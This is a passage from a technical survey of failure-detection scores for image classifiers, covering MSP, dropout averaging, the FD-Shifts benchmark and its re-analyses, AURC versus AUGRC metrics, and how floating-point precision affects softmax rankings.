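Under Bayesian theory, the MSP is still the right score, but it should be computed from predictions averaged over plausible weights. The largest entry of this average, $\bar p$, gives the probability that the predicted label is right, accounting for uncertainty about the weights. Chow's rule then applies to $\bar p$ as it would to the true probabilities. The argument for MC dropout or an ensemble is that $\bar p$ may be closer to the true probabilities than a single network's softmax output.

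There is some guarantee of this. Because the negative logarithm is a convex function,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \bar p) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_t),$$

so the average is at least as close to the truth as its members are on average. It may still be further away than the best member, and a lower divergence does not guarantee a better order.

Averaging can change the order of two inputs only if the members disagree. If all members agree on the class of input A and on the class of input B, and each is more confident on A, the averaged confidence is also higher on A. But if one member gives 0.99 on A and 0.80 on B while another gives 0.55 and 0.80, the averages are 0.77 and 0.80, which reverses the first member's order. An error that all members share stays in the average, so averaging can correct few errors when the members differ only slightly, as dropout samples of one network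 may.

Averaging helps most on unfamiliar inputs if separately trained networks extrapolate differently there. If two members give 0.99 to different classes, their average gives each class about 0.5, so the MSP falls without the need for mutual information. Pearce and colleagues suggest studying ensembles and MC dropout as ways to strengthen the partial mechanism that softmax networks already have, rather than as methods that add a new ability. Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles of five networks reduced the gap on CIFAR-100 more than either temperature scaling or self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training.

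## Benchmarks on natural images: the FD-Shifts study and its successors

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to vary the network, the images and the kind of shift, all of which affect how often the MSP ranks a classifier's predictions correctly. The benchmark also brings together scores from research communities that had seldom compared their work. Before then, nobody had tested ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the DeVries and Taylor branch against one another.

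### Design of FD-Shifts

The study trains classifiers on six datasets and tests each one on ordinary images and on several kinds of shifted images.

| Training data | Task | CNN | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | digits on house numbers | small convolutional network | held-out digits; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | VGG-13 | corruptions; CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet |
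| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | VGG-13 | corruptions; unseen sub-classes; CIFAR-10, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet |
| iWildCam | animals in camera-trap photographs | ResNet-50 | new camera locations; held-out species |
| BREEDS | ImageNet photographs in broad groups | ResNet-50 | unseen sub-classes |
| CAMELYON | tissue images, tumour or no tumour | ResNet-50 | another hospital |

The corruptions are 15 effects, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. For the sub-class test on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues grouped the classes into super-classes, left one class per group out of training and tested on those classes. For the held-out digits and species, they withheld a random 40% of classes, chosen anew for each run.

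Each dataset has two classifiers: the convolutional network (CNN) in the table and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The ViT was pretrained on the large ImageNet collection and then fine-tuned on the dataset in question.

The study compares 13 scores on these classifiers. Three need a single pass: the MSP, the maximum logit and the entropy. Five combine 50 dropout passes: the MSP of the averaged output, the averaged maximum logit, the predictive entropy, the expected entropy and the mutual information. Three are learned: ConfidNet, the DeVries and Taylor confidence, and the Deep Gamblers reservation. The other two are the dropout-averaged MSP of the Deep Gamblers network and the Mahalanobis distance, which is used only with the ViT. The study does not include deep ensembles. It computes all softmax outputs in 64-bit arithmetic,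 because rounding at lower precision damages the ranking.

Jaeger and colleagues used 1,000 validation images to decide separately for each single-pass score whether to train the network with dropout, so two scores on the same dataset may come from different networks. Each result is an average over five runs, except on CAMELYON, where results varied a lot and there were ten runs, and on BREEDS, where there were two. The main table gives these averages without any measure of spread.

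### Ordinary test images

The table below gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, of the CNN on unshifted images. Lower is better.

| Score | iWildCam | CIFAR-100 | CAMELYON | BREEDS | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 70.2 | 10.1 | 8.19 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Maximum logit | 90.2 | 87.6 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 6.38 | 5.49 |
| Dropout-averaged MSP | 52.6 | 67.0 | 6.93 | 7.79 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
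| Mutual information (dropout) | 53.5 | 76.9 | 7.40 | 8.19 | 5.71 | 4.91 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 72.7 | 5.04 | 8.30 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 91.3 | 33.8 | 9.71 | 5.22 | 7.27 |
| Deep Gamblers, reservation | 101 | 89.8 | 4.08 | 11.0 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| Deep Gamblers, dropout-averaged MSP | 54.8 | 66.3 | 4.30 | 7.05 | 5.29 | 4.63 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They count both the plain MSP and its dropout-averaged version as softmax baselines, which is reasonable for testing newly proposed scores against simple ones. But dropout averaging is also the standard low-compute approximation to Bayesian inference, and with the CNN it beat the plain MSP on all six ordinary test sets. The study therefore doesn't show that Bayesian estimators add nothing to softmax confidence.

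The gains from dropout averaging are mostly small. It lowered the AURC by 2% on SVHN, by 5% to 7% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and BREEDS, by 16% on iWildCam and by 31% on CAMELYON. Part of this improvement comes from better classification, since accuracy rose on four of the six datasets, by as much as 1.2 points. The failure AUROC rose on all six, by between 0.1 and 1.4 points, though the smallest of these increases could be noise.

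For CAMELYON, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the plain MSP also used a dropout-trained network, selected on validation images, so the gain there should come from the 50 passes at test time. On the other three datasets, the gain also reflects a difference in training.

With the CNN, the plain MSP was never the best score on ordinary images, but it was within 20% of the best on five datasets. The exception was CAMELYON, where ConfidNet halved the MSP's AURC. ConfidNet works on a finished classifier and both networks had an accuracy of 94.0%, so the whole improvement came from better ranking, with a failure AUROC of 95.6% for ConfidNet and 89.2% for the MSP. This gain is far larger than any from dropout in the table, and it shows that a network's features can hold information about its errors that its softmax output has lost.

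ConfidNet did not repeat its CAMELYON success elsewhere. On iWildCam its AURC was more than twice that of the MSP, and its failure AUROC was 70.8%, against 89.1% for the MSP, with almost the same accuracy. A short training schedule does not seem to be the reason, since ConfidNet trained for eight epochs on iWildCam and only four on CAMELYON. On the two CIFAR datasets it ranked errors better than the dropout-averaged MSP but had a worse AURC, because dropout made the classifier more accurate.

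The Deep Gamblers reservation score did worse than the plain MSP on four datasets. But the network trained with the Deep Gamblers loss had the lowest AURC on CIFAR-100, BREEDS and SVHN when its own dropout-averaged MSP was used as the confidence score. The loss had the unintended effect of improving the classifier's softmax output more than it improved on softmax as a confidence score.

A difference between two scores can also come from the networks that produced them. On CIFAR-100, entropy had an AURC of 77.0, much worse than the MSP's 70.2. Both had a failure AUROC of 87.4%, but the entropy came from a network with 73.3% accuracy and the MSP from one with 75.1%, so the difference in accuracy explains the AURC gap. On CAMELYON, which has two classes, the two scores had the same AURC, as they must if they come from the same network.

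### Corruptions, new places and another hospital

Under covariate shift the effect of dropout depends on the classifier.

| AURC × 1,000 | iWildCam, new locations | BREEDS, new sub-classes | CAMELYON, other hospital | CIFAR-100, new sub-classes | CIFAR-10, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MSP | 69.5 | 175 | 143 | 230 | 93.0 |
| CNN, dropout-averaged MSP | 65.9 | 173 | 151 | 217 | 81.4 |
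| ViT, MSP | 70.6 | 105 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 9.77 |
| ViT, dropout-averaged MSP | 145 | 108 | 304 | 76.3 | 18.2 |

With the CNN, dropout averaging helped on every shift except CAMELYON's, and it lowered the AURC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 289 to 269. With the ViT, it hurt on all of these shifts. It raised the ViT's AURC almost fivefold on CAMELYON's shifted images, although it lowered the AURC from 0.09 to 0.05 on images from the original hospitals.

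Most of the damage on CAMELYON comes from the classifier. With dropout, the ViT's accuracy at the other hospital was 60.5%, against 83.4% without. If a classifier has accuracy $a$, even a perfect ranking of its predictions leaves an AURC of

$$(1 - a) + a \ln a .$$

For $a = 0.605$ this is about 0.091, or 91 on the scale of the table, so no confidence score could have brought the dropout classifier down to the 62.5 that the plain MSP reached on the other network. The ranking also got worse, with failure AUROC dropping from 78.6% to 64.4%.

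The 50 passes are not the only possible cause of this, because the two ViTs on CAMELYON also differ in training: one used dropout and a learning rate of 0.003, the other no dropout and a rate of 0.001. Jaeger and colleagues picked the learning rates by the AURC on 1,000 validation images from the original hospitals, after a single run for each rate. The classifiers were right on 99.6% of ordinary test images, so they would make about four errors on 1,000 validation images. A choice based on so few errors is close to arbitrary, and it may have had a large effect on the results at the other hospital.

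The comparison is cleaner on CIFAR-100, where both versions of the ViT used the same learning rate and were trained with dropout. On unseen sub-classes, dropout averaging improved the failure AUROC from 81.8% to 83.2%, but accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.7% and the AURC rose. On corrupted images, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 72.6%. Leaving dropout on at test time therefore seems to lower this pretrained network's accuracy on shifted images by more than the better ranking makes up for.

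The main claim holds up best for the ViT under covariate shift. Either the MSP or the single-pass entropy had the lowest AURC on five of the six shifts, and on the sixth, CAMELYON, the maximum logit narrowly beat the MSP, 61.0 to 62.5. With the CNN, the learned scores mostly did poorly under these shifts. The DeVries and Taylor confidence was worse than the MSP on all six. Deep Gamblers training, which had more than halved the AURC on ordinary CAMELYON images, raised it from 143 to 273 on images from the other hospital. ConfidNet kept some of its advantage there, with an AURC of 132.

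Jaeger and colleagues also looked at what happens to a fixed threshold. They used a procedure that picks the threshold with the largest coverage for which

$$P(\text{risk} > r^*) < \delta ,$$

where $r^*$ is the error rate the user will tolerate and $\delta$ the accepted chance of exceeding it. They tried it on CIFAR-100 with ConfidNet and $r^* = 0.15$. The guarantee held on ordinary test images without any calibration of the scores, but it failed as the corruptions grew stronger, and it failed sooner for the looser settings of $\delta$. A score may still rank errors fairly well on corrupted images while the threshold chosen beforehand lets through more of them than promised.

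### Mutual information and the two kinds of uncertainty

Expected entropy is usually read as data uncertainty and mutual information as model uncertainty. If that reading is right, expected entropy should do better on ordinary images and mutual information on unknown classes.

FD-Shifts supports the predicted difference between expected entropy and mutual information only on ordinary images. There expected entropy generally had the lower AURC, for example 72.5 against 76.9 on CIFAR-100 with the CNN. Mutual information was expected to do better on unknown classes, but with the CNN it did so in only two of eleven tests, both with the CIFAR-100 network and both by a small margin. Expected entropy was better in eight, and one was a tie. The clearest case is the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, which look nothing like its training photographs. Mutual information separated them from correct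 predictions with an AUROC of 90.4%, against 96.2% for expected entropy and 95.8% for the MSP of a single pass. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the measures do not distinguish the two types of uncertainty in practice.

A plausible reason is that dropout samples of one network share most of their weights, so they can all agree on the same wrong class for an unfamiliar image. On a borderline image, small random changes push some samples to one side of the boundary and some to the other, so mutual information rises for the same inputs as entropy. That would also explain why mutual information did not do as badly on ordinary images as the worked examples in the theory suggest it could. It trailed the dropout-averaged MSP on all six ordinary sets with the CNN, but on iWildCam the gap was only 53.5 to 52.6. Separately trained networks may disagree in more useful ways, but the FD-Shifts results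 cannot show whether they do.

### Unknown classes, where the MSP loses

In FD-Shifts, other scores beat the MSP only when test images come from classes that the network does not know, especially when those images come from a different dataset. The AURC then has a high floor, because every prediction on an unknown class is wrong. With the CIFAR-10 network and the SVHN images, only 24.6% of the graded predictions are correct, so the formula above gives a floor of about 409. The MSP's AURC was 429 and the maximum logit's was 421, a difference of 2%, but the MSP's excess over the floor is 20 and the maximum logit's is only 12. For the SVHN network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the floor is about 48, the MSP's AURC is 55.1 and the maximum logit's is 52.2.

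The maximum logit did not always win. When the CIFAR-100 network met SVHN images, it was worse than the MSP, by 544 to 533.

With the ViT, the Mahalanobis distance was often the best score on unknown classes. Its AURC was 222, against 255 for the MSP, when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the new images came from Tiny ImageNet. When the network was trained on a subset of the SVHN digits and the new images showed the remaining digits, the AURCs were 124 and 147. Jaeger and colleagues write that, apart from this SVHN result, the advantage of such scores vanishes when the new classes resemble the old ones. But in their table, the Mahalanobis distance also had the lowest AURC of all the ViT scores when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the new images came from CIFAR-100, and vice versa.

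The Mahalanobis distance detects errors on familiar classes poorly. Its AURC was 188 on ordinary iWildCam images, against 86.1 for the MSP, and 4.71 on BREEDS, against 1.89. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which did not use the FD-Shifts protocol, found a similar weakness in a feature-distance score. Its image classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The MSP detected them with a failure AUROC of 92.3% and an AURC of 8.6, against 82.2% and 18.5 for the distance score. Fusing the MSP and entropy with the distance score gave an AURC of 13.6, worse than the MSP alone. The experiment used a single training seed, but that is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap in AUROC.

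The wins on unknown classes may partly reflect differences other than class, since house numbers also differ from CIFAR photographs in source, framing and background. To separate these effects from that of a new class, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set for classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those classes come. Because the same process gathered both, the new images differ from the training images in class and in little else.

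Finding classes that are truly new was difficult. "Frozen dessert" is unsuitable because ImageNet-1K contains "ice cream", and "viola" is unsuitable because few people can tell a viola from a violin in a photograph. Yang and colleagues removed every class above or below a training class in the WordNet hierarchy and dropped all organisms because their categories overlap inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six more reviewing the images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

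They then ran nine detection scores on 13 network architectures. To compare the two kinds of shift, they sorted the images of new classes by visual distance from ImageNet-1K and did the same for ImageNet-R, a set of images that belong to known classes but look different. At equal distance, the modern scores were more sensitive to the change of appearance than to the change of class. For example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the predicted class, but the image ranked as much less familiar under two of the modern scores, ViM and ReAct. The modern scores detected the new classes barely better than the MSP did.

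Yang and colleagues also explain why newer detectors had looked better on earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks count misclassified photographs of known classes as familiar, which penalizes the MSP because it is usually low for these photographs. The newer scores give them higher confidence, which improves the benchmark result but misses errors that a failure detector has to catch. Their ability to detect new classes hardly changes. These results show in practice the conflict between the two rejection regions that Zhu and colleagues derived.

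Yang and colleagues say that the failure-detection studies, including FD-Shifts, all show that no modern detector of unfamiliar inputs surpasses the MSP. That is fair for FD-Shifts as a whole, but it leaves out the far new-class results above. Yang and colleagues' own dataset makes those results less impressive, since it suggests that part of the detectors' advantage comes from a change of image source. The results are still useful, because a filter on a deployed classifier may well receive images from an unexpected source and should reject those the classifier gets wrong.

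### A larger set of scores and a statistical test

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, adopted the FD-Shifts protocol and extended it to about 20 scores, many with several variants. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-100 super-classes and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset that FD-Shifts had used only for testing. They tuned each score's settings on validation data and evaluated it by AURC and AUGRC.

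With so many scores, some will come out on top by luck. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier therefore used the Friedman test, which works on ranks. Suppose $k$ scores compete on $N$ blocks, where a block is one combination of training data, test data, training method and metric. In each block the best score gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. If $\bar R_j$ is the average rank of score $j$, the test statistic is

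$$Q = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_j \bar R_j^2 - 3N(k+1).$$

$Q$ is zero when all average ranks are equal and grows as they spread out. If $Q$ is large enough, one compares the scores in pairs, dividing the difference of two average ranks by $\sqrt{k(k+1)/6N}$ and correcting for the number of pairs. Scores that do not differ significantly form a group, and the group with the best ranks is the top group.

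Suppose three scores are compared on four blocks and always rank in the order A, B, C. Their average ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and $Q = 4 \times 14 - 48 = 8$, the largest possible value. Dividing the rank differences by 0.71 puts A and C 2.8 units apart, which is significant, and A and B 1.4 units apart, which is not. A and B therefore share the top group even though A ranked above B on every block. Being in the top group means that the test found no significant difference from the best score, which is weak evidence that they perform equally well when there are few blocks.

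For misclassifications on ordinary test images, the top groups consisted mainly of scores computed from the softmax probabilities. With VGG-13, the MSP and a generalised entropy that uses only the largest few probabilities led these groups. With the ViT, the groups also included the Rényi entropy and the collision entropy $-\ln \sum_k p_k^2$, which ranks predictions in the same order as the DOCTOR score. This agrees with FD-Shifts, which compared fewer methods.

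The evidence is less independent than the test assumes, because AURC and AUGRC count as separate blocks although both are computed from the same predictions. This makes $N$ larger without adding data. If the blocks are as Claros Olivares and Brockmeier define them, those for one ordinary test set can differ only in training method and metric, so there cannot be many. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that the groups do not show how large the differences are.

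For unknown classes, they sorted the test sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. With VGG-13, the maximum logit and the related energy score did well on near sets. On farther sets, the best scores were based on the geometry of the features, such as the distance to the nearest decision boundary or the similarity to a class's typical features. With the ViT, a score based on gradients and one based on how well a few main directions reconstruct the features did consistently well. Here too, the MSP thus does worse relative to other scores as distance from the training classes increases.

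They also compared single-pass configurations with ones that average 50 dropout passes, using the configuration with the lowest AUGRC from each group on each test set.

| Training data | Classes | Best AUGRC × 1,000 without dropout passes | With dropout passes | New-class test sets where dropout passes were better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.91 | 4.54 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 super-classes | about 20 | 145.7 | 144.6 | 4 of 8 |
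| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 4 of 8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 97.1 | 91.4 | 8 of 8 |

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier interpret this as a trade-off that depends on the number of classes. In their view, dropout hurts on simple tasks but helps on complex ones, because the model uncertainty it captures becomes a more robust signal there.

The table supports that reading only loosely. Each figure is the best of many configurations, so the two columns can differ in score and training method as well as in dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best result without dropout passes used Deep Gamblers training, and the best result with them used "ConfidNet". The latter label is misleading because ConfidNet does not change the classifier, so the entry is an ordinary network trained with the log-loss. The best result on it could have come from any of the 20 scores.

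The CIFAR-10 row also disagrees with FD-Shifts, where dropout averaging improved the MSP's AURC on CIFAR-10 from 5.62 to 5.23. Traub and colleagues' closed formula for AUGRC puts the two studies on the same scale. The accuracy and failure AUROC that Jaeger and colleagues report for the CNN give an AUGRC of about 5.0 for the plain MSP and 4.6 with dropout averaging. The second figure is almost the same as the 4.54 in the table. On CIFAR-100 the formula gives 54.6 and 53.1, close to the 54.4 and 52.6 that Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found.

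The disagreement is due to the 3.91, which comes from a Deep Gamblers network without dropout passes that beat everything else on CIFAR-10. This result is not evidence that dropout averaging makes a given network's MSP worse. Picking the best of many results from FD-Shifts in the same way gives a near tie on CIFAR-10, with 5.22 for the DeVries and Taylor confidence and 5.23 for the dropout-averaged MSP.

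The link with the number of classes is also doubtful. There are only four datasets, and they differ in difficulty as much as in number of classes. In FD-Shifts, dropout averaging with the CNN gave its largest gain, 31%, on CAMELYON, which has two classes, and a gain of 5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

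## Re-analyses: how the metric and numerical precision change the ranking

Researchers have ranked the FD-Shifts scores more than once. Changing only the metric, or only the numerical precision of the softmax computation, moves some scores, including the MSP, by several places.

### Each classifier makes its own errors

Failure AUROC works well for comparing two scores on one classifier. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) objected to using it to compare classifiers, as Jaeger and colleagues later did, because each network makes its own errors and two failure AUROCs therefore come from two different tests. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs usually avoids this problem, because an image from another dataset is unfamiliar whichever network processes it.

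*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) similarly warns that the area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, can rise either because detection improves or because the classifier makes more errors. Jaeger and colleagues add that, when errors count as the positive class, this area is typically largest at the start of training, when the network makes the most errors.

Failure AUROC can penalize methods that improve the classifier. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions and gets 90 right. Five of its ten errors have lower confidence than every correct prediction, and the other five sit in the middle of the correct ones. The failure AUROC is 0.75. Suppose averaging over dropout passes then corrects four of the five low-confidence errors, all but the lowest, and leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. The failure AUROC falls to 0.57, because only one low-confidence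 error remains and the four newly correct predictions rank below the other five errors. But the network accepts no more errors than before at any confidence threshold, and fewer at the lowest thresholds.

### The ConfidNet reversal

Corbière and colleagues, who proposed ConfidNet, reported that it had a higher failure AUROC than dropout-averaged softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this with their own networks. On both datasets, ConfidNet had the best failure AUROC of the 12 scores they compared on CNNs. But by AURC it ranked fourth on CIFAR-10 and sixth on CIFAR-100, behind dropout-averaged maximum softmax probability on both.

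| CNN, ordinary test images | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout-averaged MSP | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100, dropout-averaged MSP | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 | 53.1 |

The CIFAR-10 reversal is weak evidence because the differences are only 0.1 points in failure AUROC and 2% in AURC, with no measure of spread. The differences on CIFAR-100 are much larger.

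On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separates errors from correct predictions better than the plain MSP does when classifier accuracy is equal. In a separate test of numerical precision, Jaeger and colleagues report an MSP failure AUROC of 87.3% and an AURC of 77.4 for a network with 73.3% accuracy, the same as ConfidNet's. ConfidNet beat the MSP on both measures. The MSP in the main FD-Shifts table had a better AURC than ConfidNet, at 70.2, because its network was trained without dropout and had 75.1% accuracy. The more accurate classifier improved AURC more than ConfidNet did. FD-Shifts has no entry that combines ConfidNet with the dropout-averaged classifier, which might have had both advantages.

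### Where AURC puts its weight

AURC settles the comparison because it reflects accuracy and ranking together. Ashukha and colleagues recommended a close relative, the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the number of rejected predictions. Traub and colleagues accept the aim but object to how AURC combines the two factors. They set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

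- It reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It measures ranking quality as AUROC does, by how many swaps separate the given order from a perfect one.
- It works for any confidence score, including scores that do not come from the softmax.
- It works for error measures other than right or wrong, such as the overlap scores common in image segmentation.

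Failure AUROC does not account for accuracy and works only when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. Log-likelihood and the Brier score also measure calibration and apply only to predicted probabilities. AURC fails the second and third requirements because of the weight it gives to each error.

Sort $N$ predictions from most to least confident. An error at position $t$ raises the selective risk by $1/k$ at every position $k$ from $t$ onwards, so it adds

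$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k} \approx \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{N}{t}$$

to the AURC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) likewise writes AURC as an average loss with a logarithmic weight, $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking. In AUGRC the same error adds $(N-t+1)/N^2$, which falls in a straight line from top to bottom.

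The FD-Shifts test set for CIFAR-10 has 9,000 images. With both metrics multiplied by 1,000, as is usual, an error at the top of the confidence ranking adds 1.08 to AURC and 0.11 to AUGRC, while an error in the middle adds 0.08 and 0.06. The CNN scores on CIFAR-10 range from 5.22 to 6.38 in AURC, so a single mislabelled image could account for nearly the whole spread if it were at the top of one score's ranking in every run.

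A system can therefore have a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse failure AUROC. Suppose system A makes ten predictions and gets the most and the least confident ones wrong. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its failure AUROC is 0.5. System B gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident predictions wrong, for an accuracy of 0.7 and a failure AUROC of 0.43. Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC. B has the better AURC (0.259 against 0.303), but A has the better AUGRC (0.10 against 0.165).

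AURC is not obviously wrong here, because a user who keeps only the three most confident predictions gets no errors from B and one from A. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes this kind of argument. The study focuses on the low-coverage region, to which AUGRC gives less weight, and so does not use AUGRC as a headline metric. It also found that AUGRC and excess AURC ranked methods in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

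Traub and colleagues' best evidence against AURC is a case on CIFAR-10. The Deep Gamblers reservation score had a better failure AUROC than the entropy of dropout-averaged predictions, and its network was more accurate, but its AURC was worse. The network made 446 errors, and the four most confident ones caused the first peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. This supports their objection, because a detector should not be penalised for giving high confidence to a correctly classified but mislabelled image. The AURC ranking does not always hold, though. In FD-Shifts' averages over five runs, the reservation score had the slightly better AURC, 5.39 against 5.43.

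AURC and AUGRC do not distinguish harmless errors from serious ones if answers are scored only as right or wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models when errors differ in severity, proves that two systems can have the same AURC but different utility. The proof extends to any metric that depends only on the order of the errors, including AUGRC in its usual form. The general definition of AUGRC allows errors to be weighted by severity, but the closed formula then no longer holds.

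### Deriving the AUGRC formula

The formula follows from drawing two predictions at random. AUGRC averages, over all coverages, the share of cases that are both wrong and kept. Averaging over coverage amounts to using the confidence of a randomly chosen prediction as the threshold. If no scores are tied, AUGRC is therefore the probability that the first of two random predictions is wrong and has higher confidence than the second.

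Both predictions are wrong with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$. Either is equally likely to have the higher confidence, so this case contributes $\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$. The first is wrong and the second correct with probability $\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})$, and the wrong one then has the higher confidence with probability $1-\text{AUROC}_f$. Adding the two cases gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2 .$$

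Traub and colleagues reach the same result with integrals. They also describe AUGRC as the probability that two random predictions are both wrong, or that one is wrong and the other is correct but less confident. That probability is twice the AUGRC, because it includes both orders of the pair.

The formula satisfies their second requirement. The slope with respect to failure AUROC is $-\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$, and the slope with respect to accuracy is

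$$-\bigl[\text{acc}\,(1-\text{AUROC}_f) + \text{AUROC}_f\,(1-\text{acc})\bigr].$$

Both slopes are negative for any accuracy strictly between 0 and 1. When accuracy and failure AUROC are both 0.90, the slope is $-0.09$ for failure AUROC and $-0.18$ for accuracy, so one point of accuracy has the same effect as two points of failure AUROC.

Take two systems:

| System | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Ranking term | Error term | AUGRC |
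|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 0.0140 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.0088 | 0.0032 | 0.0120 |

System 2 ranks its errors less well than system 1 but leaves fewer undetected, averaging about 120 per 10,000 cases over all coverages against 140 for system 1. System 2's failure AUROC could drop to 0.853 before the two averages became equal.

The same split explains the CIFAR-100 result for ConfidNet. On the scale of 1,000, ConfidNet's ranking term is 1.4 lower than that of the dropout-averaged MSP (21.7 against 23.1) because it ranks better, but its error term is 5.6 higher (35.6 against 30.0) because it is less accurate.

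### How far the order moves

Traub and colleagues applied both metrics to 13 scores from the FD-Shifts CNNs. Using 500 random resamples of each test set, they report that the three best scores changed on five of the six ordinary test sets. In their list of ranks on the original test sets, the top three change only on BREEDS, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

On BREEDS, switching from AURC to AUGRC moves the dropout-averaged MSP from third place to seventh, dropout entropy from fourth to ninth, and the plain MSP from sixth to fourth. The ranks exaggerate the differences, since the AUGRC is 6.86 for the plain MSP and 6.89 for the dropout-averaged one. Part of the movement also comes from tuning, because the training settings were selected on validation data separately for each metric. With separate settings, the entropy of the Deep Gamblers network rises from seventh to second on BREEDS, but with the same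 settings for both metrics it goes from joint first to second.

For the comparison between a single softmax pass and 50 dropout passes, the change of metric matters less than these ranks suggest.

| Ordinary test set | AUGRC × 1,000, MSP | AUGRC × 1,000, dropout-averaged MSP | Reduction in AUGRC | Reduction in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON | 8.13 | 5.64 | 31% | 31% |
| iWildCam | 48.0 | 42.8 | 11% | 16% |
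| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.56 | 8% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 3% | 5% |
| SVHN | 3.44 | 3.40 | 1% | 2% |
| BREEDS | 6.86 | 6.89 | none | 5% |

With AUGRC, dropout's advantage shrinks on four datasets and disappears on BREEDS, where dropout averaging had improved the ranking but lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.4%. Dropout keeps a clear advantage on CAMELYON and iWildCam.

### Softmax values that round to 1

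Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. At 32 bits, the default precision, this happens when the combined probability of the other classes is below about $3\times10^{-8}$. If only one other class has non-negligible probability, the gap between the two largest logits must be about 17.3 for this to happen, compared with 8.3 at 16 bits and 37.4 at 64 bits.

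Two predictions with logit gaps of 18 and 25 have MSPs that fall short of 1 by about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ and $1.4\times10^{-11}$, so the one with the gap of 25 should rank higher. In 32-bit floating point both round to 1, and their order is lost.

Jaeger and colleagues noticed the effect when they stored logits at 16 bits to save disk space and the MSP became much worse at ranking errors. Returning to 32 bits did not fully solve the problem, which was worst for the pretrained ViT, a more accurate and more confident model than the CNN.

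| Classifier and data | Precision | MSPs that round to 1 | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 16 bits | 92.2% | 69.30% | 7.614 |
| | 32 bits | 81.8% | 85.85% | 3.480 |
| | 64 bits | 1.9% | 94.90% | 0.950 |
| ViT, BREEDS | 32 bits | 52.6% | 88.88% | 4.559 |
| | 64 bits | 0.4% | 94.35% | 1.893 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 1.5% | 93.73% | 5.620 |
| | 64 bits | 0.0% | 93.73% | 5.617 |

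The classifier's accuracy is the same in each version, so the whole difference comes from how the scores rank the predictions. At 32 bits, a user of the ViT on CIFAR-10 could not keep only the most confident half of predictions, because 82% of predictions share the top score.

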